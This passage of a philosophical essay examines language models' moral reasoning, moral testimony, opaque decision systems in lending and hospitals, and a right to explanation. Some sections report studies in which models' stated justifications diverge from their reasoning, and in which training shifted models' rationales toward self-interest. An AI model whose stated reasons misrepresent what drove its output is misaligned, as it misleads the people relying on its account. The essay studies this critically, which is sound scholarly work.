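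Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then each scored the 3,389 defences, giving 6,778 sets of scores. They scored whether the claims in each defence were reasonable to believe, were relevant to the conclusion, and together supported it well enough. People settled cases where the judges disagreed about whether a defence had failed.

Most defences did fairly well. Average scores ran from 0.71 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, and hardly any claims were irrelevant. The failure rates varied far more:

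| Model | Average score | Defences that failed on at least one count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% |

The table leaves out three models whose failure rates were between 7 and 12 percent.

Both judges were also among the nine models, which is a reason for caution about the ranking. Being a judge didn't obviously help Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest failure rate and failed its own defences about as often as GPT-5.4 failed them. The judges agreed on 89.6 percent of defences, well above the roughly 70 percent expected if each had failed 18 percent of defences at random.

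A larger doubt is whether the scoring counts reasonable concessions as failures. Weak defences contained more words such as "might" and "perhaps", and most lost marks for qualifying a claim under questioning. Only 2.1 percent of the scores were for a contradiction or an abandoned position. But in a dilemma chosen for its difficulty, becoming less certain after a good question may be the right response. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't distinguish a justified concession from an evasive one. A hospital that chose the model with the lowest failure rate might therefore get the one that concedes least often.

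### When the argument changes

The researchers also compared the type of argument in the reasoning with the type in the justification for eight of the nine models, leaving out GPT-5.4 because nobody outside OpenAI could read its reasoning. The types differed in 20.5 to 42 percent of dilemmas, depending on the model. Most arguments in both weighed actions against values, but arguments from consequences made up about 8 percent of the reasoning and about 16 percent of the justifications.

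Some of the differences may be labelling errors, because a single judge assigned every type. If that judge labelled 90 percent of texts correctly, two texts with the same type of argument would receive different labels almost 19 percent of the time, which is close to the lowest rate in the study. But random errors would not explain why arguments from consequences doubled, so the justifications do seem to have presented some verdicts in different terms.

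A person may also reach a view for one reason and defend it with another that she finds easier to explain. But the argument she gives is then a poor guide to her view of the next case, as with Robbins's chess player. If a model gave weight to a promise in its reasoning but cited only good consequences in its justification, the hospital would wrongly expect it to favor breaking the promise whenever that did more good.

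Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, see value in reasons even when their origin is doubtful. They argue that an audience can judge even an account composed after the fact, because it reveals which norms the model tends to follow. When they trained three models further on examples that broke norms of fairness, the models' rationales shifted from safety towards self-interest. A collection of rationales is therefore useful evidence about training, but whoever trains the model can also change the reasons that patients receive.

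### Moral performance and moral competence

Surviving hard questions doesn't show that a verdict is right. A utilitarian argument for putting Tom first and a deontological argument for putting Patient B first could both earn full marks under the procedure of Henselmans and colleagues. Henselmans and colleagues describe it as a minimal filter, which removes arguments that contradict themselves or rest on false premises.

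It may, however, reveal something about the model. In Nature, Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance (giving morally appropriate outputs) from moral competence (giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). They argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will continue to perform well in many situations. Joshua May, a co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026) that it is possible to perform well without understanding. A model with a perfect record on familiar dilemmas might have matched them to published discussions, and would then be unreliable on a case that nobody has discussed.

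Haas and colleagues therefore want tests with unfamiliar cases, and tests that change one detail at a time. The verdict should change, for example, if a man lies to his wife to hide an affair rather than a surprise party, but not if he lies on a Tuesday rather than a Monday. They also want to vary the form of the question, since some models have given opposite answers to the same question when they had to reply briefly in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

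Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, add that most tests point out the morally important features in advance and rarely check whether a model can recognise that it needs more information. In real material, such as a patient's file, the moral features aren't marked. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, likewise doubt that existing evaluations capture the reasoning that real situations require.

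Henselmans and colleagues take their results as evidence that models do not merely imitate moral arguments, since imitation should break down under specific questions. This seems too generous, because the questions follow standard patterns and a model trained on a vast amount of argument has seen many good answers to them. The same researchers report elsewhere that these models give inconsistent verdicts when they act as agents, so a model that can defend a verdict will not necessarily reach it consistently. May does not think that current systems have moral competence, though he allows that future ones might.

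### The dispute over moral testimony

Even if a future model passed all these tests, it would still be unclear whether anyone should act on its moral verdicts without understanding why they are right. Philosophers have long debated the same question about relying on other people's moral verdicts, under the name of moral testimony.

Taking somebody's word is normally harmless, as when a traveller believes a stranger about the time of the last train. The philosopher Alison Hills contrasts this with the case of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to think it raises moral issues. Eleanor asks a reliable friend instead of working through the issues herself. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

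Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain in her own words why it is wrong and to draw the right conclusion about a similar case. Hills thinks this matters because people should do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and should be able to justify themselves to others. She concludes that adults have strong reasons not to settle moral questions by trusting someone else's verdict. They may still seek advice, provided they use it to improve their own grasp of the question.

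Sarah McGrath raises a puzzle about moral deference. If there are moral truths, and some people are better at finding them, then deferring to those people should be as ordinary as deferring to a doctor. Yet it seems strange to defer on a moral question to someone who has no more factual information than you do. McGrath calls this pure moral deference. It may seem strange partly because moral expertise is hard to check. Nobody can look up the moral answers separately to see how often an adviser was right, the way anyone can compare weather forecasts with the weather.

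Defenders of moral testimony point to cases in which refusing to defer would be arrogant. Karen Jones describes Peter, who lives in a shared house and often can't see why the women there consider an applicant sexist. He has good evidence that they notice things he misses, so he should trust their judgment before he can see the sexism himself. Paulina Sliwa argues that Eleanor's case seems odd because of what it suggests about Eleanor, and that people are often right to rely on moral advice when a question is difficult or their own interests may bias them.

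David Enoch defends moral deference by appealing to risk. He imagines that he regularly supports his country's wars at first and later concludes that they were unjust, while a friend opposes the same wars from the start. If he insists on following his own judgment next time, he preserves his moral independence by exposing other people to a greater risk of serious wrong, so he ought to defer to his friend.

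Enoch's argument is convincing when the adviser is more reliable and a mistake would harm other people. But it doesn't refute Hills's point about justification. Someone who defers to a friend because the friend has usually been right still can't say what is wrong with this particular war.

### An ethics committee that follows a model

In a hypothetical case, a hospital ethics committee must advise on the treatment of Mrs Lind, who has been unconscious and on a ventilator since a stroke. She left no written instructions. Her daughter says she dreaded being kept alive by machines, and her son says her faith required accepting treatment. Three of the five members would continue ventilation. The committee then consults a language model, which returns the verdict "stop ventilation" and two pages of argument. The committee votes to follow the verdict, although none of the members sees why the daughter's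 account should outweigh the son's.

When the son asks why, the members can read him the two pages. If he replies that his mother reaffirmed her faith a month before the stroke, they can't say whether that should change the verdict, because they never grasped how the argument weighed her faith. They could ask the model again, but then they would be passing messages between it and the son. Hills's objection is strong here, and it concerns what the members can offer the son more than their own virtue.

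Enoch could answer that Mrs Lind's interests matter more than the quality of the conversation. Suppose the committee reaches the wrong view in 10 of every 100 difficult cases, and the model in only 6. The committee would then wrong four more patients or families by insisting on its own judgment, which is a serious harm to accept for the sake of being able to explain itself.

But nobody knows these two figures, and it is hard to see how the hospital would obtain them. Enoch learned that his friend was reliable because he later came to share the friend's view. The committee could try something similar. It could take 40 past cases in which it had disagreed with the model and ask new members to reconsider them at length, without seeing the model's verdict or argument. If they agreed with the model in 30, that would be some evidence in its favour.

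It is essential to keep the model's argument out of the review, because members who changed their minds after reading it might have been persuaded by its style. Henselmans and colleagues cite research in which leading models out-persuaded expert human debaters. Tailoring the model to the hospital is also a problem, because a model that had learned the hospital's outlook from its documents would agree with the new members very often without being any more reliable about what is right. Where communities disagree about such cases, as Haas and colleagues stress, a high rate of agreement in one hospital might not carry over to another. *Limitations of Computational Morality* holds that nobody can say whether AI improves people morally without first settling what moral competence is.

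The committee therefore lacks the evidence needed for Enoch's argument to apply. This could change, and in an emergency with no time for discussion, a modest reason to trust the model might be enough. In an ordinary case, the members would do better to treat the disagreement as a reason to think again. If they reread the file and find that the daughter's account is more recent and more specific than the son's, they can vote to stop ventilation on that ground and explain that reason to the son. Hills permits taking the model's advice in this way.

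### A factual premise or a moral conclusion

The committee could also have asked the model a different question. Suppose that a model trained on records of stroke patients returns a 4 percent chance that Mrs Lind will ever recognise her family again. The members might then reason as follows:

1. Mrs Lind would refuse ventilation if her chance of recognising her family again were below about 10 percent.
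2. Her chance is 4 percent.
3. A hospital should not keep ventilating someone who would refuse it.
4. So the hospital should stop.

Only the second line comes from the model. It concerns a fact about which the model may have more information than the committee, so relying on it is not pure moral deference in McGrath's sense. The members can supply the other premises themselves and defend them to the son. He can dispute the first line by describing his mother's faith, or the third by arguing that families should have a say, and in both cases the members understand what is at issue.

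They can also see how much the conclusion depends on the output. It would stand if the true chance were 8 percent, but not if it were 12 percent. The verdict "stop ventilation" contains no number to vary in this way. The hospital can also measure the prediction's reliability by tracking the outcomes of patients with similar scores. As with the asthma patients, past treatment can distort the record, since patients whose ventilation doctors stopped had no chance to recover.

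Dunne's 23 percent enters the bank's decision in the same way, because somebody at the bank chose the cutoff and can answer for it. If the model returned only "refuse", the output would hide that choice.

The wording of an output does not always make clear which of the two uses is involved. If "futile" is used of Mrs Lind's treatment in a model's output, it combines a low chance of recovery with the judgment that such a chance is not worth pursuing, although it sounds like a medical finding. Her son may reject that judgment. "In her best interests" and "unsuitable for transplant" also combine medical claims with judgments. The committee can instead ask for the chance of a specified result, such as surviving for a year or speaking again, and make the judgment itself.

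Even then, someone has chosen which result to predict. A model that predicts survival would make continued ventilation look more attractive than one that predicts whether Mrs Lind will recognise her children. If the committee leaves that choice to the developer, it also leaves the developer part of the moral question, however accurate the prediction is.

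## Whether human decision-makers are any less opaque

A loan officer who refused Dunne without using the network could tell him why, but she might be wrong about her own reasons. She might sincerely cite his debts when his accent had put her off, and nobody could inspect her brain to find out. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue from such cases that critics of opaque models often demand more of them than anyone demands of people.

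### The double-standard argument

Their target is a demand like the one that a House of Lords committee made in 2018. The committee wanted no AI system to have a substantial impact on anyone's life unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if this delayed the use of deep networks. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they object to making it a right to an account of a model's inner workings. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

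1. People often do not know what caused their decisions, and the reasons they give afterwards may be rationalisations.
2. Institutions accept people's decisions anyway, provided that they come with ordinary reasons, usually a few sentences long.
3. Explanations of the same kind are available for the outputs of opaque models.
4. How much an institution must disclose should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a model decided.
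5. So it is a double standard to demand an account of a model's inner workings.

The second line describes a practice without defending it. If officers' reasons are unreliable, Dunne could also conclude that the bank should demand more of its officers, for instance by comparing their decisions on applicants with different accents. The bank could be consistent either by lowering the standard for models or by raising the standard for officers.

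Zerilli and colleagues argue that ordinary reasons are good enough to explain a model's decisions. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes explaining behaviour by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. He calls the last of these the intentional stance. Suppose Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and wants to save for a house. Her friends would learn more from that explanation than from a complete record of her brain states. The counterpart for a model would be a counterfactual explanation or a statement of how much each factor counted.

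They allow one exception, saying that regulators would probably be right to hold models to a higher standard if models could become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

### What people know about their own reasons

The best-known evidence for the first premise comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In a study they reported in 1977, 52 passers-by examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

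The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks later objected that position may have affected the choice indirectly. Someone who compares the pairs from left to right, and finds each as good as the one before, may settle on the last. She can then correctly report her motivating reason, that she was judging quality, but miss part of the mechanical cause, the pair's position.

Choice-blindness experiments are harder to explain away. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published the first in 2005. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each. In three of the trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by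 citing a feature that only the rejected face had.

Later experiments have replicated the effect, including some on political opinions. But it doesn't show how often people are wrong about decisions they actually made. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, points out that the participants who were fooled by the swap never gave reasons for their original choice. Picking a face in a few seconds is also unlike writing a judgment over several weeks, though Zerilli and colleagues cite a review that found prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways.

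The evidence shows that people can be sincerely wrong about their reasons, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that they are as opaque as a deep network. Peters knew of no study that had compared how well people's explanations and models' explanations predict later decisions. Even so, people are probably too confident in human decision-makers. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose experiments Young (2022) summarised for the British Psychological Society, think people demand more transparency from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

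### Defending a double standard

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, accept that there is a double standard and defend it. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. Software that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on a single sensor, and when the sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. Described in terms of beliefs and desires, the software "believed" that the aircraft was going up and "decided" to correct this. That description does not help an investigator, who needs to know that one faulty sensor could bring down the aircraft.

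Explanations by design can matter for people too. If a neurological disorder makes a patient shout obscenities, the disorder explains his behaviour better than a wish to insult people would. But scientists can seldom explain human decisions this way, whereas engineers know how they designed an algorithm and can change it. Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that people are more responsible for what algorithms do than for what other people do, and should by default hold algorithms to a higher standard.

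The point about responsibility is convincing, but the example resembles Dunne's case less than it seems. Engineers wrote the rules of the flight software, so an investigator could read them and find the fault. The bank's engineers chose the network's training data, size and tests, but the training process determined its parameters. The argument implies that the bank has a duty to disclose those choices, but disclosing them would not make the calculation readable.

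Their other argument concerns models to which nobody can usefully ascribe beliefs. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures from 1,200 pixel values and relies on an intermediate quantity such as

x₁⁷ × (1 / x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

No sentence beginning "the network believes that" captures this. Dennett holds that ascribing beliefs to a system makes sense only if it helps predict what the system will do. If it doesn't help for some models, ordinary explanations of them are unavailable, and the third premise of the double-standard argument is false for those models.

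Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people must then rely on explanations by design. But the formula is already part of the design, and if Dunne's network used a similar one, he couldn't do anything with it. For these models, a higher standard would have to mean testing them more, or not using them where someone is owed a reason.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that opaque models may be as transparent as people but still rejects the argument because, in his view, what matters is how safe the hidden processes are. He argues that human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, so they go wrong in fairly uniform and predictable ways. Developers, by contrast, train models on very different data for different purposes, and a model may discriminate in ways nobody has seen before. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*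 argues that knowledge of social norms also makes human decisions easier to understand.

This is a good reason to test new models for unfamiliar failures. The comparison with humans is weaker within one bank, where 400 officers may each have different habits but a single network applies the same parameters to everyone. Human prejudice also harms people even when it is predictable. Hill accepts that the difference might disappear if opaque models were uniform, changed slowly and had a long record of predictable behaviour.

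### Explaining models by beliefs and desires

According to Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), an ordinary explanation of a model should be brief and let people predict the model's outputs much better than chance. The explanation may describe the model's "beliefs" and "desires" if that makes prediction easier, without implying that the model has a mind.

His example is a neural network that calculates prisoners' risk of reoffending from 80 inputs, using hidden layers of 10, 40 and 4 units. Its "desire" is to assign a risk score, and its "beliefs" are the facts about the prisoner and the generalisations it acquired in training. Suppose one generalisation is that a prisoner is high-risk if he is over 21 and his offence scores above 8 on a ten-point scale of seriousness, and the others concern past offences and behaviour in prison. Anyone who knows these generalisations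 can predict that the network will rate a well-behaved 18-year-old as low-risk if his only offence scores 7.

In a real network, people would have to find the generalisations with methods such as LIME, and those generalisations may hold only for cases similar to the one being explained. Zerilli wants the resulting explanations to predict the network's outputs at least as well as people's explanations predict their own decisions. He concedes that it may be impossible to measure how faithful human reasons are, so nobody can quantify this standard.

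An explanation that accurately predicts a model's outputs can also hide the most important fact about how the model reached them. Suppose a network relies on ethnicity, but the explanation cites age, which points to the same output in 90 percent of cases. The explanation predicts those outputs correctly, yet a prisoner's lawyer who reads it will not learn that ethnicity decided the score. Peters uses a similar example. Zerilli discusses the reverse case, in which an explanation cites race although the model uses only age and criminal history. He considers such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts well.

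An auditor can expose the false explanation by checking the 100 cases in which age and ethnicity point to different outputs, because the explanation will predict the wrong output in every one. Zerilli's standard would be much better if it required accurate predictions for such cases as well as for the usual mix.

Zerilli doesn't think brief explanations are always enough. Engineers may need to study a model's design to repair a malfunction, and a reviewer may be unable to judge a decision that rests on a correlation nobody can make sense of.

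### Reasons that bind later conduct

Peters thinks such comparisons overlook what people do after giving a reason. An officer who tells Dunne that she refused him because his debts exceed 40 percent of his income has committed herself to that reason. If she later approves a similar applicant with higher debts, her colleagues can call her inconsistent, so she will tend to follow her stated reason from then on, even if it played no part in refusing Dunne. Peters calls this the regulative function of giving reasons. LIME has no such effect on the model it explains, so a false explanation stays false unless somebody intervenes.

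The later choice-blindness experiments support him. When participants chose again between the same faces, they kept picking the one they had been tricked into defending. In a 2018 study by Strandberg and colleagues, participants rated a political statement and then received false feedback about their answer. Many accepted the reversed opinion as their own, and the change lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

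These results are also somewhat disturbing, because the participants were consistent with a choice or an opinion that had never been theirs. An officer who invents a reason may likewise apply it consistently to hundreds of applicants, although nobody considered whether it was a good one. Her later consistency also does not make what she told Dunne true. Peters accepts that a commitment cannot change the cause of a past decision, and his argument is about how predictable she will be in future.

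A system that the bank retrains every month seems to confirm the contrast. Suppose the bank tells 200 refused applicants in March which change would have got them a loan. In April it installs a new version of the network, and for 30 of the 200 that change is no longer enough. Nothing in the software marks this as a broken commitment. Wood and Rebera (2026) warn in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that when developers retrain systems within weeks or months, a new version may replace the old one before anyone has fully reviewed it.

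But the bank could supply the missing commitment. Before installing the April version, it could test that version on the 200 amended forms, then either retrain the network or honour the 30 offers. The March explanations would then constrain what happens to applicants in April. Peters expects that forcing a model to fit its explanations would make it less accurate and possibly redundant. That would be true if the explanations covered every case, but 200 statements about particular applicants leave almost all of the network's other decisions unconstrained. He also limits his claim to comparing one person with one automated system, so it doesn't cover a bank, which always combines the two.

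Judges who ignore their own stated reasons pose a problem for Peters, but he can accept that they exist because he claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, to the extent that people live up to their reasons. Suppose Judge Moran writes in every opinion that remorse earns a shorter sentence. Over five years she sentences 100 remorseful burglars and 100 unremorseful ones with similar records, and the average sentence is 24 months in both groups, so her stated reason has not regulated her sentencing.

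He also argues that most people must live up to them, since accusations of inconsistency are fairly rare. Moran's case shows why this is weak evidence: each of her opinions looks reasonable alone, and no defendant sees all 200 files, so she would seldom be accused either. Unlike a network, though, she can recognise that she has broken her own rule once somebody shows her the figures, and she then has to change her sentences or stop citing remorse. With a network, that demand can be made only of the people who run it.

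### What institutions add

Moran's inconsistency will be noticed only if somebody keeps records and compares them. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who thinks that public reason obliges institutions to explain automated decisions, uses this kind of check to answer the double-standard argument. As Peters summarises it, institutional norms and procedures can make up for the limits of individual minds. A judge has to hear both sides, write down her reasons and face an appeal, so her capacity for introspection matters less.

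*Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* gives the example of a solicitor. Clients often follow her advice without hearing all the reasoning behind it, but she works under professional rules and must be ready to justify the advice if asked.

Zerilli and colleagues doubt that these safeguards achieve that much. Losing parties often need permission to appeal, and higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's use of discretion or view of a witness's honesty. Groups demand justifications from their members but may accept poor ones. Zerilli and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if she added the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

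That experiment supports their doubts less than they suggest. The empty reason raised agreement from 60 to 93 percent when the person asking had five pages to copy. When she had 20, agreement was 24 percent with or without the empty reason, while a real reason raised it to 42 percent. People apparently paid more attention to the reason when agreeing meant a longer wait.

Whether a panel corrects its members depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If three officers are each right 75 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority is right

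0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 84 percent

of the time. If all three distrust the same accent, the panel gives applicants with that accent no protection.

Dunne's bank could also let him appeal to this panel against a refusal based on the network's score. Maclure's reply is therefore a reason to prefer institutions with such checks, whether a person or a model makes the first decision. But the panel could examine an officer's decision more fully than the network's. It could ask her why she gave Dunne's debts so much weight, and whether she would think differently if he had a guarantor. It could rerun the network with different facts, but could not discuss with it whether those facts ought to matter.

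*AI and the expert* (Ross 2022) proposes comparing opaque models with experts instead of ordinary people. Patients reasonably rely on doctors whose reasoning they could not follow without years of training. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Dunne must personally understand the whole calculation. But if a patient disputes a diagnosis, a second doctor can usually assess the first one's reasoning, so the opacity is shallow, in Müller's terms. There may be no expert who can do the same for a deep network.

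### Which differences should affect the standard

Many of the differences between people and models depend on how institutions treat them. A bank can keep records, hear appeals and stand by its earlier explanations whether an officer or a network makes the first decision. If it does this only for officers' decisions, asking it to do the same for the network's decisions is not a double standard.

Other differences would remain however well the bank behaved. An officer can accept a reason, follow it next time and be at fault if she doesn't. Because a scoring model can't do this, the bank has to name people who will take on those commitments for it. The model does have an advantage over the officer, since the bank can rerun it with a single fact changed but can't return her to the state she was in before she met Dunne. It is therefore reasonable to require this test for the model even though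 no officer could undergo it.

Hill's difference lies between these. Because a model can go wrong in unfamiliar ways, a bank needs to test it more before using it, but that need should diminish if the bank keeps the same version for years and learns where it fails. A bank that retrains its network every month never builds up that experience.

The double-standard argument succeeds against the demand for a complete account of the network's calculation. Nobody asks for such an account of an officer's brain, and Dunne could not use either one. But the argument does not justify giving him an explanation that misstates what the network responded to. An officer who rationalises usually doesn't know she is doing it, whereas a bank that has tested its network and found the explanation false would knowingly mislead him.

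## Whether affected people have a moral right to an explanation

Dunne can't reasonably demand a complete account of the network's calculation, but he might have a right to a more limited explanation. Such a right would give the bank a duty to explain its refusal, not just a good reason to, and the bank would wrong him if it didn't. Philosophers disagree about whether such a right exists, who holds it and what the holder can demand.

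Whether affected people have a moral right to an explanation may depend on the kind of decision. Suppose an animation studio receives 1,800 portfolios for six jobs. A neural network, trained on the portfolios of artists the studio has hired and the quality of their later work, scores each new portfolio from 0 to 100. The art directors then look at the 60 highest-scoring portfolios. Ms Pruitt, an illustrator, scores 41, and the studio turns her down without anyone opening her file.

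### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* gives the most developed argument for such a right. One of her examples is Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the police arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge, and he is eventually executed. He can't follow the rules because he doesn't know them, he can't show that he has followed them, and he has no say in what they are.

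She calls the abilities he lacks informed self-advocacy. The first is representation, the ability to make one's interests and values known to the people who set the rules. The second is agency, the ability to plan around the rules, as people do when they train for years to qualify for a post. The third is accountability, the ability to get mistakes and unfair treatment corrected. Agency depends partly on accountability, because training for years makes little sense if officials may misapply the rules and nobody can correct the mistake.

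Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a weighty and widespread interest in informed self-advocacy within hierarchical institutions that they cannot avoid.
2. Opacity threatens this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Institutions can give explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. People have a right to a protection that meets these conditions.
6. So people who are subject to such institutions have a right to explanations.

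The fifth argument comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats rights as limits on other people's discretion that are necessary and feasible ways to prevent unacceptable results. A cost is tolerable if nobody, including the bank and any customers who would pay more for their loans, could reasonably reject it.

The first premise concerns hierarchies because some people in a hierarchy make and apply rules for others, and knowledge of the rules is scattered among many employees. Vredenburgh counts an institution as unavoidable if it coerces people or distributes goods so important that people cannot realistically opt out, so private firms can qualify. Punishment is legitimate only if people had a chance to avoid it by obeying the law, and competition for scarce places is fair only if all competitors are equally able to find out what they have to do. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*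 raises a similar concern about planning, since opaque systems can stop people from shaping their lives according to their own goals.

### What the institution would have to provide

Vredenburgh doesn't ask for the causal history of Dunne's score. She asks for two kinds of explanation, both of which cite the institution's rules.

A rule-based normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it, or for applying it to the case. People need these reasons both to comment on rules and to challenge decisions. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal the rule that internet providers must treat all data equally. Someone given no account of what the rule was for could hardly have made a useful comment.

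A rule-based causal explanation states the rule and what people can generally do to satisfy it. The bank might tell Dunne that it looks for applicants who pay on time, and that people who set up automatic payments miss fewer of them. The claim about automatic payments is a fact about borrowers, whereas a counterfactual explanation describes how the network would respond if the form were filled in differently.

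The difference matters because changing an entry on a form is not the same as doing something in the world, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. If Dunne follows a counterfactual and tries to earn $12,000 more, he may have to change jobs, and if the network also counts time with the same employer, his score may not improve. Advice about borrowers in general avoids that mistake, but Dunne could follow it and become a safer borrower without his score reflecting the change.

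Advice about what to change can also give an institution power over the people it advises. In *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, Zeynep Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that tells parents what to do to keep their child, such as stop drinking, get treatment for a mental illness or move house. They would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them. This is a reason to provide normative explanations alongside causal ones, since parents who know why a change is supposed to matter can at least argue that it doesn't matter in their case.

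Vredenburgh thinks the explanation can be high-level. An Australian algorithm for detecting overpaid benefits spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first six months and nothing in the next six, when she claims benefits. The algorithm assigns $1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned $13,000 while claiming. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing more about how the system had produced their own notices. The example is less useful for neural networks, because the algorithm's method was simple division and a network may have no method that can be described so briefly.

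She also wants institutions to provide free experts and advocates, since nobody has time to master the rules of every institution that affects them. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, people received notices that cited a "failure to cooperate". Before that, they could have called a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing.

### Whether explanations are the best protection

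Karlan and Kugelberg deny that there is a general right to explanation. They consider a right to have a particular bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on public reason, and a right to an explanation of a whole system, and argue that such rights are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what people want from them. Two of these objections bear on Vredenburgh's third premise. If the bank lets Dunne correct his file, compares its refusals across groups and tests its network regularly, one can fairly ask what an explanation would add.

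Vredenburgh answers a similar objection with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint of discrimination. The friend's tip gave the family enough evidence of wrongdoing to complain without an explanation. But most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer. Without an explanation, they wouldn't know what the test was supposed to measure or whether it did so, and wouldn't see that they had grounds for complaint.

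This is a good reply to anyone who would give people evidence and leave them to interpret it. It is less effective against a proposal to give everyone an advocate, because Behm's father contributed legal knowledge, not an explanation. Vredenburgh herself suggests that free advocates could collect reports from rejected applicants and look for patterns. Such advocates might protect accountability even when nobody can explain the output.

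Her third premise is stronger when applied to planning. Dunne can learn from an audit that the bank treats people like him fairly, but not what to do before he applies again.

People may have a right to an explanation even if, as Karlan and Kugelberg argue, few unjustified decisions would come to light only through one. Perhaps few defendants are innocent people whom only a lawyer could save, yet every defendant has a right to a lawyer, partly because nobody can identify those few in advance. Nor can anyone identify in advance the refused applicants who would need an explanation to show that their refusal was unjustified. But a refused loan is usually less serious than prison, so an explanation is a less important protection than a lawyer.

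They also object that supporters of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on natural or social science. A regulator may limit a pollutant based on models that few citizens could understand, and nobody claims to be owed a personal explanation of the limit. This objection works against a right that covers only algorithms, but Vredenburgh's also covers human bureaucracies. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) likewise proposes a right to reasons for refused credit, whether a person or a system made the decision. The pollution limit is also the same for everyone, whereas the bank made a decision about Dunne in particular.

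### Whether anyone can supply the reasons

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can provide the explanations people want. On her account, identifying something that made a difference to an event at least partly explains it, and the explanation has to suit the purpose of the person asking. Someone who learns that his mortgage application failed because he lacked a long loan history can try to build one. If he wants to know whether the decision was fair, he needs to know why loan history counts. It might show that a person handles credit responsibly, or it might merely be a sign of wealth, in which case the bank is favouring people who are already well off.

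She first doubts whether anyone can reliably find the facts that made a difference to a complex system's output, though she leaves the question open. If the bank can change one fact and run the network again, it can find at least some of them. Her second doubt is more serious. The man with the mortgage wants a reason, but asking a network for its reasons may make no more sense than asking a cloud why it rained. The bank may have its own reasons, but institutions often keep theirs secret.

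Vredenburgh can reply that Dunne is asking the bank. The bank can often find the answer by studying borrowers, without examining the network, as in this made-up example.

| | Long loan history | Short loan history |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate, higher incomes | 5% | 5% |
| Default rate, lower incomes | 15% | 15% |
| Share of applicants with higher incomes | 80% | 30% |
| Default rate, all applicants | 7% | 12% |

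In the last row, loan history predicts default, but not among people with similar incomes. A bank that counts loan history is using it as a sign of wealth, and must either defend that use or stop. A statistician could detect this use of loan history without knowing how the network works internally, but it would be much harder if the network relied on a combination of facts that nobody could name.

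Taylor proposes judging automated decisions by their outcomes. During the pandemic in 2020, many pupils in the UK received calculated grades instead of sitting exams. The calculation took their schools' expected performance into account, so pupils at weak schools got lower grades. People could condemn that pattern without studying the formula. She compares her proposal to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think.

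Taylor admits that it is unclear how well information about outcomes would protect fairness and autonomy. Such information can show that a system treats a group badly, but a pupil can't learn from it whether her own grade is a mistake, nor can Dunne learn what to do next.

### The cost of explaining

Vredenburgh recognises a dilemma for her fourth premise. A simple explanation may be too inaccurate to help people, an accurate one may be too complicated for them to use, and tailoring explanations to individuals would cost too much. She answers that institutions can use the complex model to make decisions and use simpler rules that approximate it to explain them.

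This is the weakest step in her argument. She herself says that false explanations are useless or harmful, and an approximate rule gives a false explanation to everyone it doesn't fit. Babic and Cohen's rejected law-school applicant, who reapplied with the grades the straight line required, would have received such an explanation.

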